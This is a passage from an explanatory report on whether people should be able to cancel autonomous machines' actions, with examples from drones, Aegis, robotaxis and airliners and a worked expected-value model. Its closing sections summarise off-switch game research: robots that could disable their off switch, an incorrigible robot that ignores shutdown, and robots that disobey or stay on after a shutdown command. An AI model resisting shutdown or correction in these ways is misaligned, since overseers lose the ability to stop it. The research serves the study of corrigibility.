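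Each participant completed a quieter session with seven unexpected events, such as new targets or threats, and a busier one with 13. In the busier session, the super active group scored significantly higher than the active group, but not significantly higher than the manual or passive group. In the quieter session, the groups did not differ significantly. Aircraft in the super active group also spent the least time waiting for the operator's attention, but only the difference from the manual group was significant at the 5% level.

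Operators' failure to notice that an aircraft needed something accounted for 63% of the waiting time in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. One overloaded operator left an aircraft circling over a target for more than seven minutes, and it missed its three remaining targets. Operators who lost more time this way also had much lower scores. This supports letting machines do routine work without waiting for approval, because an operator can't approve a request they haven't noticed. But some of the waiting was time that aircraft spent in dangerous areas until the operator rerouted them, and letting aircraft fire automatically doesn't prevent that.

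According to the executive summary, the super active level had more cases in which an aircraft destroyed "a friendly target", but the body of the report describes these as strikes on targets that commanders had removed from the mission during the session. The operator received a red message and a sound when this happened. There were eight wrong strikes, one in the quieter sessions and seven in the busier ones. The manual group made the most, and the super active group made more than the passive and active groups.

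These numbers are too small to rank the levels. The differences were far from statistically significant, and with three people at each level, one careless operator could have produced much of the pattern. The experiment also can't show that letting the computer fire makes wrong strikes more likely, because the manual group did worst. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that manual operators had developed a fast routine for checking their aircraft and may have fired out of habit, while super active operators had become complacent and left the firing to the computer.

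The super active operators correctly stopped arming or firing 13 times. They used the veto box five times and removed the target from the aircraft's plan the other eight, which took more steps. The researchers take this as a sign that the operators understood the situation well. It also suggests that supervisors should be able to cancel the plan behind an action, since stopping one shot may leave the machine with the same wrong target.

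*Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell's later paper on the experiment, raises the possibility of automation bias, in which people don't look for evidence that a computer is wrong. It warns that management by exception may not be feasible where a wrong action has very serious consequences, such as releasing a weapon, and considers higher levels of automation more suitable for reconnaissance. This advice is sensible, though a stronger reason for it than the eight wrong strikes is that nobody can undo an explosion. It also fits the case for revocable designs, since an operator can turn a reconnaissance aircraft round if it flies to the wrong place.

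### Consent and exception compared again

The active group's poor results are weak evidence about whether a machine should ask permission before it fires, although they seem to contradict the experiment by Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, in which operators did best when the machine had to ask. Cummings and Mitchell treat their active level as the closest match to that design. But the active computer only suggested schedule changes, and the operators still did the arming and firing themselves. Many became preoccupied with getting deadlines moved and neglected more urgent tasks, so the results are better evidence that a computer's advice can distract operators.

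Other results are mixed. Cummings and Mitchell report that a second study by Ruff and colleagues found no difference between consent and exception. *Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences and Automation Management Strategies* (Liu, Reynolds and colleagues, 2013) compared the two designs in an unmanned aircraft simulator, with pilots, air traffic controllers and people with neither background as participants. It found no significant difference in performance, workload or awareness of the situation between the designs or between the three groups. The effect of the design also did not depend significantly on participants' background.

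A null result like this makes it hard to claim that asking first has a large and general advantage, but it doesn't prove that the designs work equally well, because an experiment can miss a real difference. The harm from a delay or a mistaken start also varies so much between tasks that an average across them may not be very useful. For example, an extra five seconds could be harmless for a survey flight but fatal in a dive.

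### Choosing a programme in advance on Aegis warships

Missile defence has some of the urgency of a dive towards the ground, but a wrong action can destroy an airliner. Aegis, a combat system on warships, tracks aircraft and missiles and can fire at them. In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), Michael Carey explains that the commander of an Aegis ship chooses beforehand among doctrines, which are sets of rules that give the system more freedom against some expected threats and less against others. The system then acts within those rules, without the commander approving every interception.

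A missile that appears over the horizon may leave only seconds for a decision, but the commander can choose a doctrine hours earlier, when there is time to think, take advice and see what is in the area. The commander and crew can still order the system to hold fire once a missile appears, though they have to decide quickly.

Carey thinks human approval of each action can't be the main safeguard in modern combat. It requires a communications link, enough time and an operator with attention to spare, and he argues that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. Jamming cuts the links to drones, and operators report that attacks come faster than they can meaningfully review them. He says a person who approves a machine's targets within seconds is often just signing off on the machine's judgement.

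The same argument weakens the veto, which Carey does not discuss for Aegis. He mentions air-power thinkers in NATO who would have the human keep a veto as events speed up. But a veto also requires a link, time and attention. On a ship the link is secure because the crew is on board, but time and attention can still run out. Mitchell and colleagues note that an overloaded officer coordinating a ship's air defences could fail to call off a weapon aimed at a commercial aircraft. Patriot missile batteries, often run in highly automated modes, did shoot down two friendly aircraft during the Iraq war.

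Carey also gives three reasons why choosing a programme in advance isn't enough for other weapons. Aegis ships are slow and mostly defensive, and they carry many people for each machine, so waiting for the commander to choose is practical. For a swarm of fast attack drones, the right programme could change from one street to the next. A single drone might also cross a village, friendly troops and empty enemy territory on one flight, and rules cautious enough for the village would leave most of its autonomy unused elsewhere. Changing the programme mid-flight requires a communications link, which jamming may have cut.

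Carey proposes loading a map into the drone before launch, with limits on autonomy that commanders set for each area and period. The drone would switch to its most restrictive mode when its permission expired. This could work without a link, but it is a substitute for cancelling. If civilians walk into an area marked as empty, nobody can revoke the attack unless the link still works. The proposal depends on how quickly the map goes out of date, and Carey accepts that keeping it correct as the battle moves is "the real work".

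### Robotaxis with a safety monitor

Companies can also let a human cancel a machine's actions as a temporary protection while they test it. When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, it put an employee in the front passenger seat of each car. This safety monitor could tell the car to stop but wasn't in a position to drive it. The car chose its route and manoeuvres without needing approval, so its autonomy was revocable, provided the monitor could see what it was doing and stop it in time.

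A test driver behind the wheel has more ways to intervene than a monitor with only a stop command. If a robotaxi begins to turn into the path of a bus, the driver can steer away or accelerate, whereas the monitor's stop command may leave the car in front of the bus. Stopping works better when the car is moving slowly, such as when it is creeping towards a pedestrian in a car park. The monitor's one advantage over an ordinary supervisor is that watching the car is the whole job.

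Requiring approval first would make little sense for these tests, because a monitor who had to approve each manoeuvre in a city would hold up the traffic behind the car. The company would also learn less about how the car behaves on its own. When the car acts first, each cancellation marks a moment when a person thought it was wrong.

But those records can make a car look worse than it is if the monitor stops it too readily, or better if the monitor misses its mistakes. A company that removes its monitors because they rarely intervene is therefore relying partly on how well they watched. Tesla began offering some rides in Austin without a monitor in the car in January 2026.

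## The case for leaving no power to override

A power to cancel is worthless if the action is over before anyone can react or the order to cancel arrives too late. In those cases, the supervisor loses nothing useful under full autonomy. A more contentious argument for full autonomy is that people who can intervene in time sometimes make the outcome worse, so the machine would do better on average if they couldn't.

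### Actions too fast to cancel

In a frontal crash, a car's airbag controller has a few hundredths of a second to decide whether to fire, and the bag then takes about as long to fill. No driver could press a cancel button in that time.

Stabilisation is just as fast, but it continues throughout the flight. The X-29, an experimental jet that NASA flew in the 1980s, was so unstable that its computers corrected its control surfaces up to 40 times a second. The pilot chose where the nose should point, and the computers kept it there. A pilot who suspended the corrections for even a second might have lost the aircraft.

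Speed is a good reason to leave out a cancel button but not an off switch, because people can still decide in advance whether a fast function should be on. Many cars have a switch that turns off the front passenger's airbag, because an airbag can kill a baby in a rear-facing seat. A parent can use the switch before a journey, even though nobody could cancel the airbag once it began to fire.

### Machines out of reach

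A radio signal takes about three to 22 minutes to reach Mars. When NASA's Perseverance rover landed there in February 2021, the delay was about 11 minutes and the descent through the atmosphere took about seven. By the time controllers heard that the descent had begun, the rover was already on the ground, so they couldn't have cancelled any of it. They had made their decisions earlier, when they chose the landing site and wrote the rules the spacecraft would follow.

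The same delay matters much less for a drive that lasts several days. If controllers see that the rover has set off towards the wrong rock, they can cancel the rest of the drive and lose only the time already spent. A machine can therefore be fully autonomous when it lands and revocable when it drives, because the usefulness of an override depends on how long the delay is compared with the action.

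A robot on Mars is unavoidably too far away for a human to cancel its actions in time, but other machines are out of reach because someone chose to send them there. For example, a drone loses its link when it flies into heavy jamming, and its owner could have kept it away. The fact that nobody could then cancel the drone's actions doesn't justify launching it.

### When intervening makes things worse

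An override helps when a person cancels a machine's mistake, but cancelling a correct action does harm. If that harm outweighs the help, the machine is safer without an override.

The best-known example of people overriding a correct machine is a collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev and a DHL cargo Boeing 757 were converging at the same height. A Swiss air traffic controller, working alone at two workstations, noticed late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the two aircraft's coordinated collision avoidance systems instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed the system, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction without knowing about the automatic ones. The aircraft collided less than a minute after his first instruction, killing all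 71 people on board.

If both crews had followed the automatic instructions, the aircraft would almost certainly have missed each other. But the Tupolev's crew had to choose between two contradictory instructions, and the rules at the time didn't rank them clearly. Under international rules, pilots must now follow the automatic instruction even if a controller contradicts it, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

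Airbus later connected the collision avoidance system to the autopilot, starting with the A380 in 2009, so that the aircraft can fly the climb or descent by itself unless the pilots disconnect the autopilot. This change from approval-first to revocable autonomy deals with much of the problem at Überlingen without removing the pilots' power to cancel.

Military accidents provide evidence both for and against removing the human power to override. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, reported a descending military one. In some of the Patriot missile accidents of 2003, the system misidentified a target and a human operator confirmed the attack.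 A machine acting solely on its own identification might have spared the airliner, but it would still have fired in those Patriot cases.

The argument depends on an average, which accidents like these can't provide. Investigators examine collisions in detail, but they rarely hear about flights on which a pilot ignored a bad instruction and nothing happened.

### Airbus and Boeing limits

Airbus and Boeing disagree about whether a pilot should be able to overrule the aircraft. Both define a flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads within which an aircraft flies safely. Kahn and colleagues describe Airbus's limits as "hard" because the pilot cannot exceed them, and Boeing's as "soft" because a determined pilot can exceed them despite the warnings.

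Suppose a pilot suddenly sees a mountain ahead. In an Airbus, the pilot can pull the control stick all the way back, and the computers will make the plane climb as steeply as it can without stalling the wing or loading the structure beyond 2.5 times the force of gravity. In a Boeing, the pilot has to judge these limits from warnings and the feel of the controls, and could pull too hard or too little.

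Soft limits are better if the only way to save the aircraft is to risk damaging it. In 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 rolled over and dived towards the Pacific. The recovery subjected the aircraft to about 5 g and damaged it badly, but the crew landed it. A hard limit of 2.5 g would have slowed the recovery, and the aircraft might have run out of height. But an Airbus's computers also limit how far it can bank, so they might have prevented the dive.

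Hard limits apply only in normal operation, because the computers need reliable sensors to enforce them. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447. The autopilot switched itself off, the aircraft lost its stall protection, and the crew stalled it. It crashed into the Atlantic. Kahn and colleagues report concern after the crash that such protective automation may erode pilots' flying skills. Pilots may then be out of practice when a failure removes the protection.

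Kahn and colleagues consider both approaches effective when the manufacturer applies them consistently in design, training and operation. Both have good safety records, so this view is reasonable, and it weakens the claim that letting pilots exceed the limits does more harm than good. If letting them do so were very dangerous, Boeing's airliners should have a noticeably worse record for this kind of accident, though many other differences between the aircraft could hide a small effect.

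### The safety record of driverless taxis

Robotaxis provide much more data. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest American service with nobody at the wheel. Its own analysis, *Safety Impact*, covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It compares Waymo's crash rates with a human benchmark, which is based on police records and mileage for ordinary streets in the same areas and weighted towards the districts where Waymo drives most.

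Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) provide an independent check in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. Companies had to report even trivial contacts during the period studied, so the researchers read the reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024.

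| Analysis | Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Waymo | Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues | Any injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues | Serious enough to report to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

Waymo's figures imply that its cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. The figures include every crash, regardless of fault. The gap is widest at junctions, where Waymo cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with an expected 404. It is much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169.

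For crashes with any injury, Waymo raises the human crash rate to account for the 32% that a federal agency estimated are not reported to police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be smaller, but still about 74%. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper, applied the company's method to the first 56.7 million miles.

### What independent researchers dispute

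Few of the critics deny that Waymo's cars crash less often than the average driver. They question whether the average driver is the right comparison and how widely the result applies.

Teoh and colleagues point out that the human figures include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so they don't show how Waymo compares with careful drivers. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. That helps explain the lower injury rate, but not the 68% reduction in crashes overall. Waymo did slightly worse than human drivers in Austin, although that result is based on only two crashes.

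The age of the vehicles can't explain much of the difference in injury claims between Waymo and human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles that compared Waymo with the latest human-driven cars, since newer cars might be safer whoever drives them. Waymo still had 90% fewer claims for bodily injury.

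Some researchers would rather compare robotaxis with the professional drivers they replace. One team, covered in Gothamist's *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers*, considers for-hire drivers 14 times safer than typical ones. Miller, who writes the transport newsletter *Changing Lanes*, quotes and rejects a claim by the group Impact NYC that Waymo has a higher rate of serious crashes than New York's for-hire fleet. According to Gothamist, the research team counted only three serious Waymo crashes nationwide, all outside New York. With so few crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from about a fifth of the observed rate to almost three times it. The comparison is still worth making, but Waymo says no public source gives both crashes and mileage for professional drivers across a wide range of crash types.

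Deaths are even harder to assess. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman argued that nobody knew whether Waymo was saving lives, because the company would need perhaps 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average driver. Waymo was then giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, and it has driven far more since. His concern still applies to the IIHS analysis, which found no deaths, because at the human rate Waymo would have been in only about one fatal crash over that distance.

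The record also covers only one company. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that inconsistent data leave no common standard for judging companies' safety claims. Other robotaxi companies publish little or no mileage data, so researchers can't calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that files federal crash reports, but it compares the mix of crash types, so it can't show whether a company's cars crash often.

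Fewer crashes per mile might not mean fewer crashes in total. In Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (2026), the journalist David Zipper warns that robotaxis could lead people to make more car trips or abandon public transport. The article also notes that traffic injuries and deaths haven't fallen in San Francisco, and that pedestrian deaths in Phoenix rose between 2019 and 2023. These trends reveal little about Waymo, because people drove about 222 billion miles in the areas and years where Waymo drove 50 million.

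More importantly, none of these studies tests the power to override. They compare robotaxis with human drivers, but the argument for full autonomy depends on comparing a robotaxi that nobody can override with the same robotaxi when somebody can. Waymo's test drivers have sometimes taken over to avoid a possible collision, so interventions have some value, but interventions could also cause crashes. Public data can't show which effect is larger, because Waymo doesn't publish mileage for its supervised cars. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report supervised and driverless mileage separately, which would make the comparison possible.

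### What riders and remote staff can cancel

A Waymo rider can change the destination or ask the car to pull over. Remote staff can provide information the car requests, such as details about a blocked road, and suggest a way round, but the car does the driving and can reject a suggestion. If the car brakes for a cyclist, neither the rider nor the staff can stop it from braking.

A trip can be revocable even if emergency braking isn't, because a trip lasts much longer. A rider who notices after ten minutes that the car is going to the wrong airport can still avoid most of the wasted travel. Emergency braking lasts a few seconds, and a remote worker would have to see the video, understand it and send a command within that time. Cancelling the braking halfway could also be worse than braking fully or not braking at all.

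The rider's power is also limited to asking for a stop. If the car has stopped for a plastic bag, the rider can't order it to drive on. This prevents the rider from wrongly overriding a stop and sending the car into a real obstacle, but it leaves the rider stuck when the car is too cautious. When the car is empty, only remote staff can cancel its trip.

### Clarke's forecasts

Clarke made his forecasts in April 2019, shortly after the second Boeing 737 MAX crash. The US president had suggested that pilots should be able to take control of their aircraft easily and quickly. Clarke thought this foreshadowed an edict that would limit automation on passenger aircraft to steps 5 and 6 of his scale (notify-first and revocable autonomy) and prohibit step 7.

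No such general ban followed, and Airbus airliners with hard limits still carry passengers. A literal ban would also have covered the fast stabilising functions that Clarke assigns to step 7. His forecast has held up better for larger decisions, such as where to fly and whether to land. Airliners still have pilots who can disconnect the autopilot. Before the 737 MAX returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS, the software involved in both crashes, so that pilots could always overcome it by pulling on the control column. In 2023, China certified the EHang EH216-S, a small passenger aircraft with no pilot on board, but ground staff supervise its flights and can intervene.

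Clarke was more pessimistic about what he called "less structured decisions", where he saw little prospect that the public would accept automated decision-making even if a person could revoke it. He doesn't say which decisions he means, but elsewhere in the article he lists public roads among the places with much less structure than a factory.

If Clarke's doubt that people would accept revocable decisions extends to driving, robotaxis are evidence against it. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, reported in July 2026 that Waymo was operating in 11 US cities and had completed tens of millions of trips. Its riders accept a car whose braking nobody can cancel, which goes further than accepting a revocable decision. However, Clarke may have been thinking of decisions about welfare benefits or credit, which his article also discusses, and robotaxis are little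 evidence about those.

Paying for a ride is also different from public acceptance, since pedestrians and other drivers share the road without having chosen the service. According to Teoh and colleagues, two crashes damaged public confidence and shut down whole programmes. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in 2023. In the Governors Highway Safety Association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the association's head complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. He may be right that this is inconsistent, but it means that one bad crash could end public acceptance, whatever the average safety record.

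### Rare failures, shared faults and refusal

A machine can perform very well on average and still fail badly in conditions its designers didn't foresee. In 2008, faulty sensor data led the computers on Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, to push the nose down twice while it was cruising, injuring more than 100 people. The computers were applying a protection against stalling that normally makes the aircraft safer. When the captain pulled back on his control stick, he couldn't override it at first.

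An override may be most useful in rare cases, which hardly affect an average over millions of ordinary miles. Waymo's record so far, for example, comes from cities without much snow, so it can't show how the cars would manage in a blizzard. People also cope badly with unfamiliar failures, as the Air France crew did, but a person who can see the machine's surroundings has some chance of noticing when it fails because it has misread them.

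A software fault can also affect every vehicle that runs the software, so a thousand robotaxis may repeat the same mistake across several cities, whereas a driver with a dangerous habit endangers only the people near one car. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites Reuters reports that Waymo recalled about 1,200 cars after minor collisions in 2025, and that Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox recalled its software after a crash in Las Vegas. A company can repair a whole fleet with one update, which is much easier than retraining thousands of drivers, but only after it discovers the fault.

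The 737 MAX shows how valuable an override can be when a fleet shares a fault. On the evening before the first crash, a different crew was flying the same aircraft when MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. They switched off the electric motors that MCAS used to move the tail surface and landed safely. Without that switch, they would probably have crashed too.

One argument for full autonomy is that an override can give designers an excuse for weaker engineering. MCAS depended on a single sensor, and Kahn and colleagues cite a finding by US accident investigators that Boeing had based its hazard ratings on assumptions about how pilots would respond. The pilots responded differently. If Boeing had assumed that nobody could intervene, it would have had a stronger reason to use a second sensor, as it did after the crashes. This is a reason to design a machine as if nobody will rescue it, which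 designers can do without removing the override.

Even if self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, there is still the question of who should be allowed to impose the remaining risk. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier describes the objection that a drug company can't escape the rules for clinical trials by arguing that cancer patients would have died anyway. He finds both this objection and the argument that self-driving cars would reduce deaths compelling. The objection is strongest for pedestrians, who are exposed to the danger but have no other part in the trial.

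Full autonomy also removes people who could refuse an instruction. If a dispatcher tells a taxi driver to go through a flooded underpass, the driver can say no. A robotaxi follows its company's rules, and there is no driver to refuse if those rules are reckless. Clarke warns that handing action to machines shifts power from individuals to the organisations, mostly large ones, that control the machines. A rider who can end the trip keeps a little of that power, but a pedestrian crossing in front of the car has none.

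## A calculation that compares the three designs

The arguments for the three designs depend on the same four quantities: how often the machine is wrong, how much harm a wrong action does, how often the supervisor fails to stop it, and how much is lost by waiting. The small model below combines them. It is this report's own illustration, and its numbers were chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, not to describe a real machine.

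The approach is old. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed choosing between a human and a machine by comparing expected values. Their method uses the rates at which each misses real failures and reacts to false ones, the losses from wrong decisions and the gains from right ones, and the probability of a failure.

Suppose a machine's action is bad with probability p. A bad action loses L and a good one gains G. The supervisor fails to stop a bad action with probability m, the miss rate. In a revocable design, a share f of the loss occurs before the supervisor can cancel. In a notify-first design, the veto window reduces the value of every action, good or bad, by c.

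| Design | Average value of an action |
|---|---|
| Full autonomy | (1 − p)G − pL |
| Revocable | (1 − p)G − pL[f + (1 − f)m] |
| Notify-first | (1 − p)G − pLm − c |

The term in square brackets is the share of the loss that still occurs, on average, with a revocable design. The early part, f, occurs whatever the supervisor does, and the rest, 1 − f, occurs only if the supervisor misses the bad action.

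The notify-first value minus the revocable value is pLf(1 − m) − c. Announcing first is better when c is smaller than pLf(1 − m), the early harm from bad actions that the supervisor would have caught. A veto window can't help with actions the supervisor misses, so it is worth more when the supervisor is attentive.

### Working through the numbers

Suppose one action in five is bad (p = 0.2), a good action gains G = 10, and a bad action that nobody stops loses L = 20. A tenth of the loss occurs before revocation (f = 0.1), and the supervisor misses 30% of bad actions (m = 0.3). Averaged over all actions, good ones then contribute 8, and bad ones subtract 4 if nobody stops them.

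| Design | f = 0.1 | f = 1 | f = 0.1, and the supervisor also cancels 10% of good actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Revocable | 6.52 | 4 | 5.72 |
| Notify-first | 6.8 − c | 6.8 − c | 6 − c |
| Notify-first beats revocable if c is below | 0.28 | 2.8 | 0.28 |

With f = 0.1, both designs that let the supervisor intervene are much better than full autonomy, as long as the loss from waiting is small. The two are close to each other, and announcing first is better only if waiting loses less than 0.28, or about 3% of the gain from a good action. A delivery drone that loses almost nothing by waiting ten seconds before take-off should announce its flight. A car that would miss its gap in the traffic probably shouldn't wait.

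An action that nobody can undo, such as dropping a parcel, has f = 1. The power to revoke it has no value, so the revocable design falls to 4, the same as full autonomy. The threshold rises tenfold to 2.8, and a veto window becomes worthwhile even if it has fairly large drawbacks.

Designers could easily underestimate f by assuming that a cancel button restores everything. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which concerns software agents, warns that having an undo command is not enough to justify autonomy. Somebody also has to check that the recovery works and leaves no irreversible effects behind.

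### The cost of cancelling good actions

If wrongful revocation affects 10% of good actions, the average loss is 0.8 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.8. Both designs lose the same amount in this model, so their advantage over full autonomy shrinks, but the rule for choosing between them doesn't change.

The revocable design outperforms full autonomy as long as the supervisor cancels fewer than about 31% of good actions. That limit applies when the machine is wrong a fifth of the time. If the machine is wrong only 1% of the time and everything else stays the same, the limit drops to about 1.3%, so a supervisor who cancels one good action in 50 would do more harm than good. The argument for removing the override therefore gets stronger as machines improve.

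The case for full autonomy gets weaker again if the rare mistakes are severe. With p still at 1% but L at 200 instead of 20, the supervisor could cancel almost one good action in eight before the override stopped being worthwhile. A low error rate is therefore not enough to justify full autonomy. Designers also need to know how severe the remaining errors are, and they know least about the rare ones.

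In *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) use probability theory to argue that whether a human should always have final authority depends on the context, and that a car sometimes needs to take authority from the driver on its own initiative.

### What the model leaves out

The model's biggest simplification is to use the same miss rate, m, for both designs. This rate would be lower for the revocable design if mistakes became obvious once the action started. If the supervisor misses 30% of bad actions after a notice but fewer than about 22% once the action has begun, the revocable design does better even if waiting has no downside. But m could equally be higher for the revocable design, because some mistakes are obvious in a message and hard to see in motion. A difference of a few percentage points in m can matter more than the early harm that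 the veto window is meant to prevent.

The miss rate also depends on how long the window lasts. Suppose each second of waiting reduces the value by 0.03. If the supervisor misses half of the bad actions with a three-second window, notify-first is worth 5.91. If a ten-second window cuts the misses to 30%, the value rises to 6.5. But if a full minute only cuts them to 25%, the value falls to 5.2, because the extra delay outweighs the benefit of catching a few more bad actions. The best window is therefore somewhere between three seconds and a minute, and even the ten-second one falls just short of the revocable design's 6.52.

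Likewise, f can vary for the same action, because a supervisor who cancels late prevents less of the harm than one who cancels at once. Cancelling can even do more harm than letting the bad action finish, such as when a car stops halfway across a junction. In that case, f is greater than 1. With f = 1.2, the revocable design is worth 3.44, less than full autonomy.

Some designs give the supervisor two chances to cancel, one before the action and one during it, as UN Regulation 171 requires for system-initiated lane changes. If the driver misses 30% of bad lane changes at each stage, and the misses are independent, the value is 7.56 − c, which is better than either design alone unless the loss from waiting, c, is large. A driver who misses the notice because they are asleep will also miss the lane change. If every miss has a cause that affects both stages, the second chance adds nothing and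 the value falls back to 6.8 − c.

The model ignores the burden that messages place on people. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), on software assistants, counts the burden of interrupting people and asking them questions separately from that of rolling back a mistake. It also argues that authorisation can't be just another factor to weigh, because a large enough benefit could then outweigh it. The same objection applies here, since an average can favour a manoeuvre that benefits the passenger but harms a pedestrian.

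### The off-switch game

So far the calculation has taken the designer's side. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked whether a robot that could disable its own off switch would have any reason to leave it working. Their robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it is unsure how good a particular action would be. Call the action's unknown value U. The robot can:

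- act at once, bypassing the human, which yields U;
- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- tell the human what it intends to do and wait, after which the human either lets it act or switches it off.

In the game, acting at once corresponds to full autonomy. Waiting could correspond to either notify-first or approval-first, because the human always makes a choice rather than staying silent. The game has no stage where the action is under way, so nothing in it corresponds to revocable autonomy or to f.

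Hadfield-Menell and colleagues first assume a rational human, who knows U and blocks the action exactly when U is negative. If the robot waits, the result is U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, so waiting is worth the mean of max(U, 0). If the robot doesn't wait, it has to choose, without knowing U, between acting and switching itself off, and the better choice is worth max(mean of U, 0).

Waiting can never be worse, because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0. Its mean is therefore at least as large as both the mean of U and 0. If the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better. With the numbers used earlier, waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, whereas acting at once is worth 4.

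The argument holds even if the robot is very confident, though it then gains less by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the argument to a standard result in decision theory, that free information can't be expected to make a decision worse. Here, the robot learns from the human's choice whether the action is good.

### When the human makes mistakes

Suppose instead that the human chooses wrongly with probability q, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 8(1 − q) − 4q, or 8 − 12q. The notify-first formula gives the same result if the veto window causes no loss and the human misses bad actions and wrongly revokes good ones at the same rate, q. When q is one third, waiting is worth 4, the same as acting without asking. When q is higher, the robot does better by acting without asking.

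*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) shows that the robot's best choice depends on only five quantities: the probability that the action is good, its average value when good, its average value when bad, the human's probability of judging correctly when it is good, and the same probability when it is bad. Separating the last two is useful because it distinguishes a nervous supervisor who cancels even good actions from an inattentive one who allows even bad ones.

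Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They argue that it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler can't judge how well it is driving. They also found that an overconfident robot is hard to correct, but one that is less confident than the evidence justifies is less useful, so designers can't just make the robot as unsure as possible.

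In today's cars and aircraft, engineers rather than the software decide whether the cancel button works. They can still use the game to test whether a person should be able to block an action. That ability is worth providing when the machine could well be wrong and the person is good at telling when it is.

### Objections to the game

How much human error the robot can tolerate depends heavily on its confidence. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes a robot assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. The robot believes the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice always answers correctly. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, the robot does better by booking without asking.

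In that example, with an error rate of 2%, asking lowers the robot's expected payoff by only about 0.3 out of 40. The more serious problem is that the robot's confidence may be misplaced. Neth points out that the game was supposed to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly, but once humans can send misleading signals, whether the robot defers depends on its starting beliefs about those preferences. Designers may find these beliefs just as hard to get right.

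Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. A robot could learn from Alice's refusal and still book the hotel. Deferring means giving up that option, so the rule that free information never hurts doesn't guarantee deference. Some robots might not even value the information. For example, one designed to give extra weight to the worst case may avoid evidence that could mislead it.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) show that when people give imperfect orders, a robot that works out their underlying preferences, and sometimes disobeys as a result, can serve them better than one that follows the orders literally. But the robot does worse if its model of the person is wrong, and Milli and colleagues suggest that robots should err on the side of obedience.

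A bad enough model of what people value removes the safeguard. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a robot with a sign error in that model, which can make it mistake harm for benefit. Such a robot may have no reason to obey a shutdown command. This is a strong objection to relying on the robot's uncertainty, because a shutdown command matters most when something in the robot has gone wrong.

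When the human and the machine each have private information, the machine can get better results by sometimes acting without asking, even if the human is perfectly rational. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has code for deleting files. Only the assistant knows whether the code was written for an old or a new operating system, and only the human knows which system the computer runs. Old code does little harm on a new system, but new code crashes an old one. If the assistant always asks, the best average result is 1. If it runs old code at once and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75.

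Knowledge can be split in the same way between a vehicle and its supervisor. A car may detect a cyclist whom the supervisor can't see, while the supervisor may know that the road ahead floods. Garber and colleagues find that giving the supervisor better information never lowers the best achievable result, but that under the best policy the machine may then defer less often.

### Repeated actions and the cost of asking

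The original game has one round, and the human can answer without penalty. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) changes both assumptions. In a game with 100 rounds, a robot that receives a shutdown command after its first proposal may do better by staying on and proposing something else. Freedman and Gleave fix this by giving the human a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without shutting the robot down. Clarke makes a similar distinction between cancelling one action and revoking a machine's authority.

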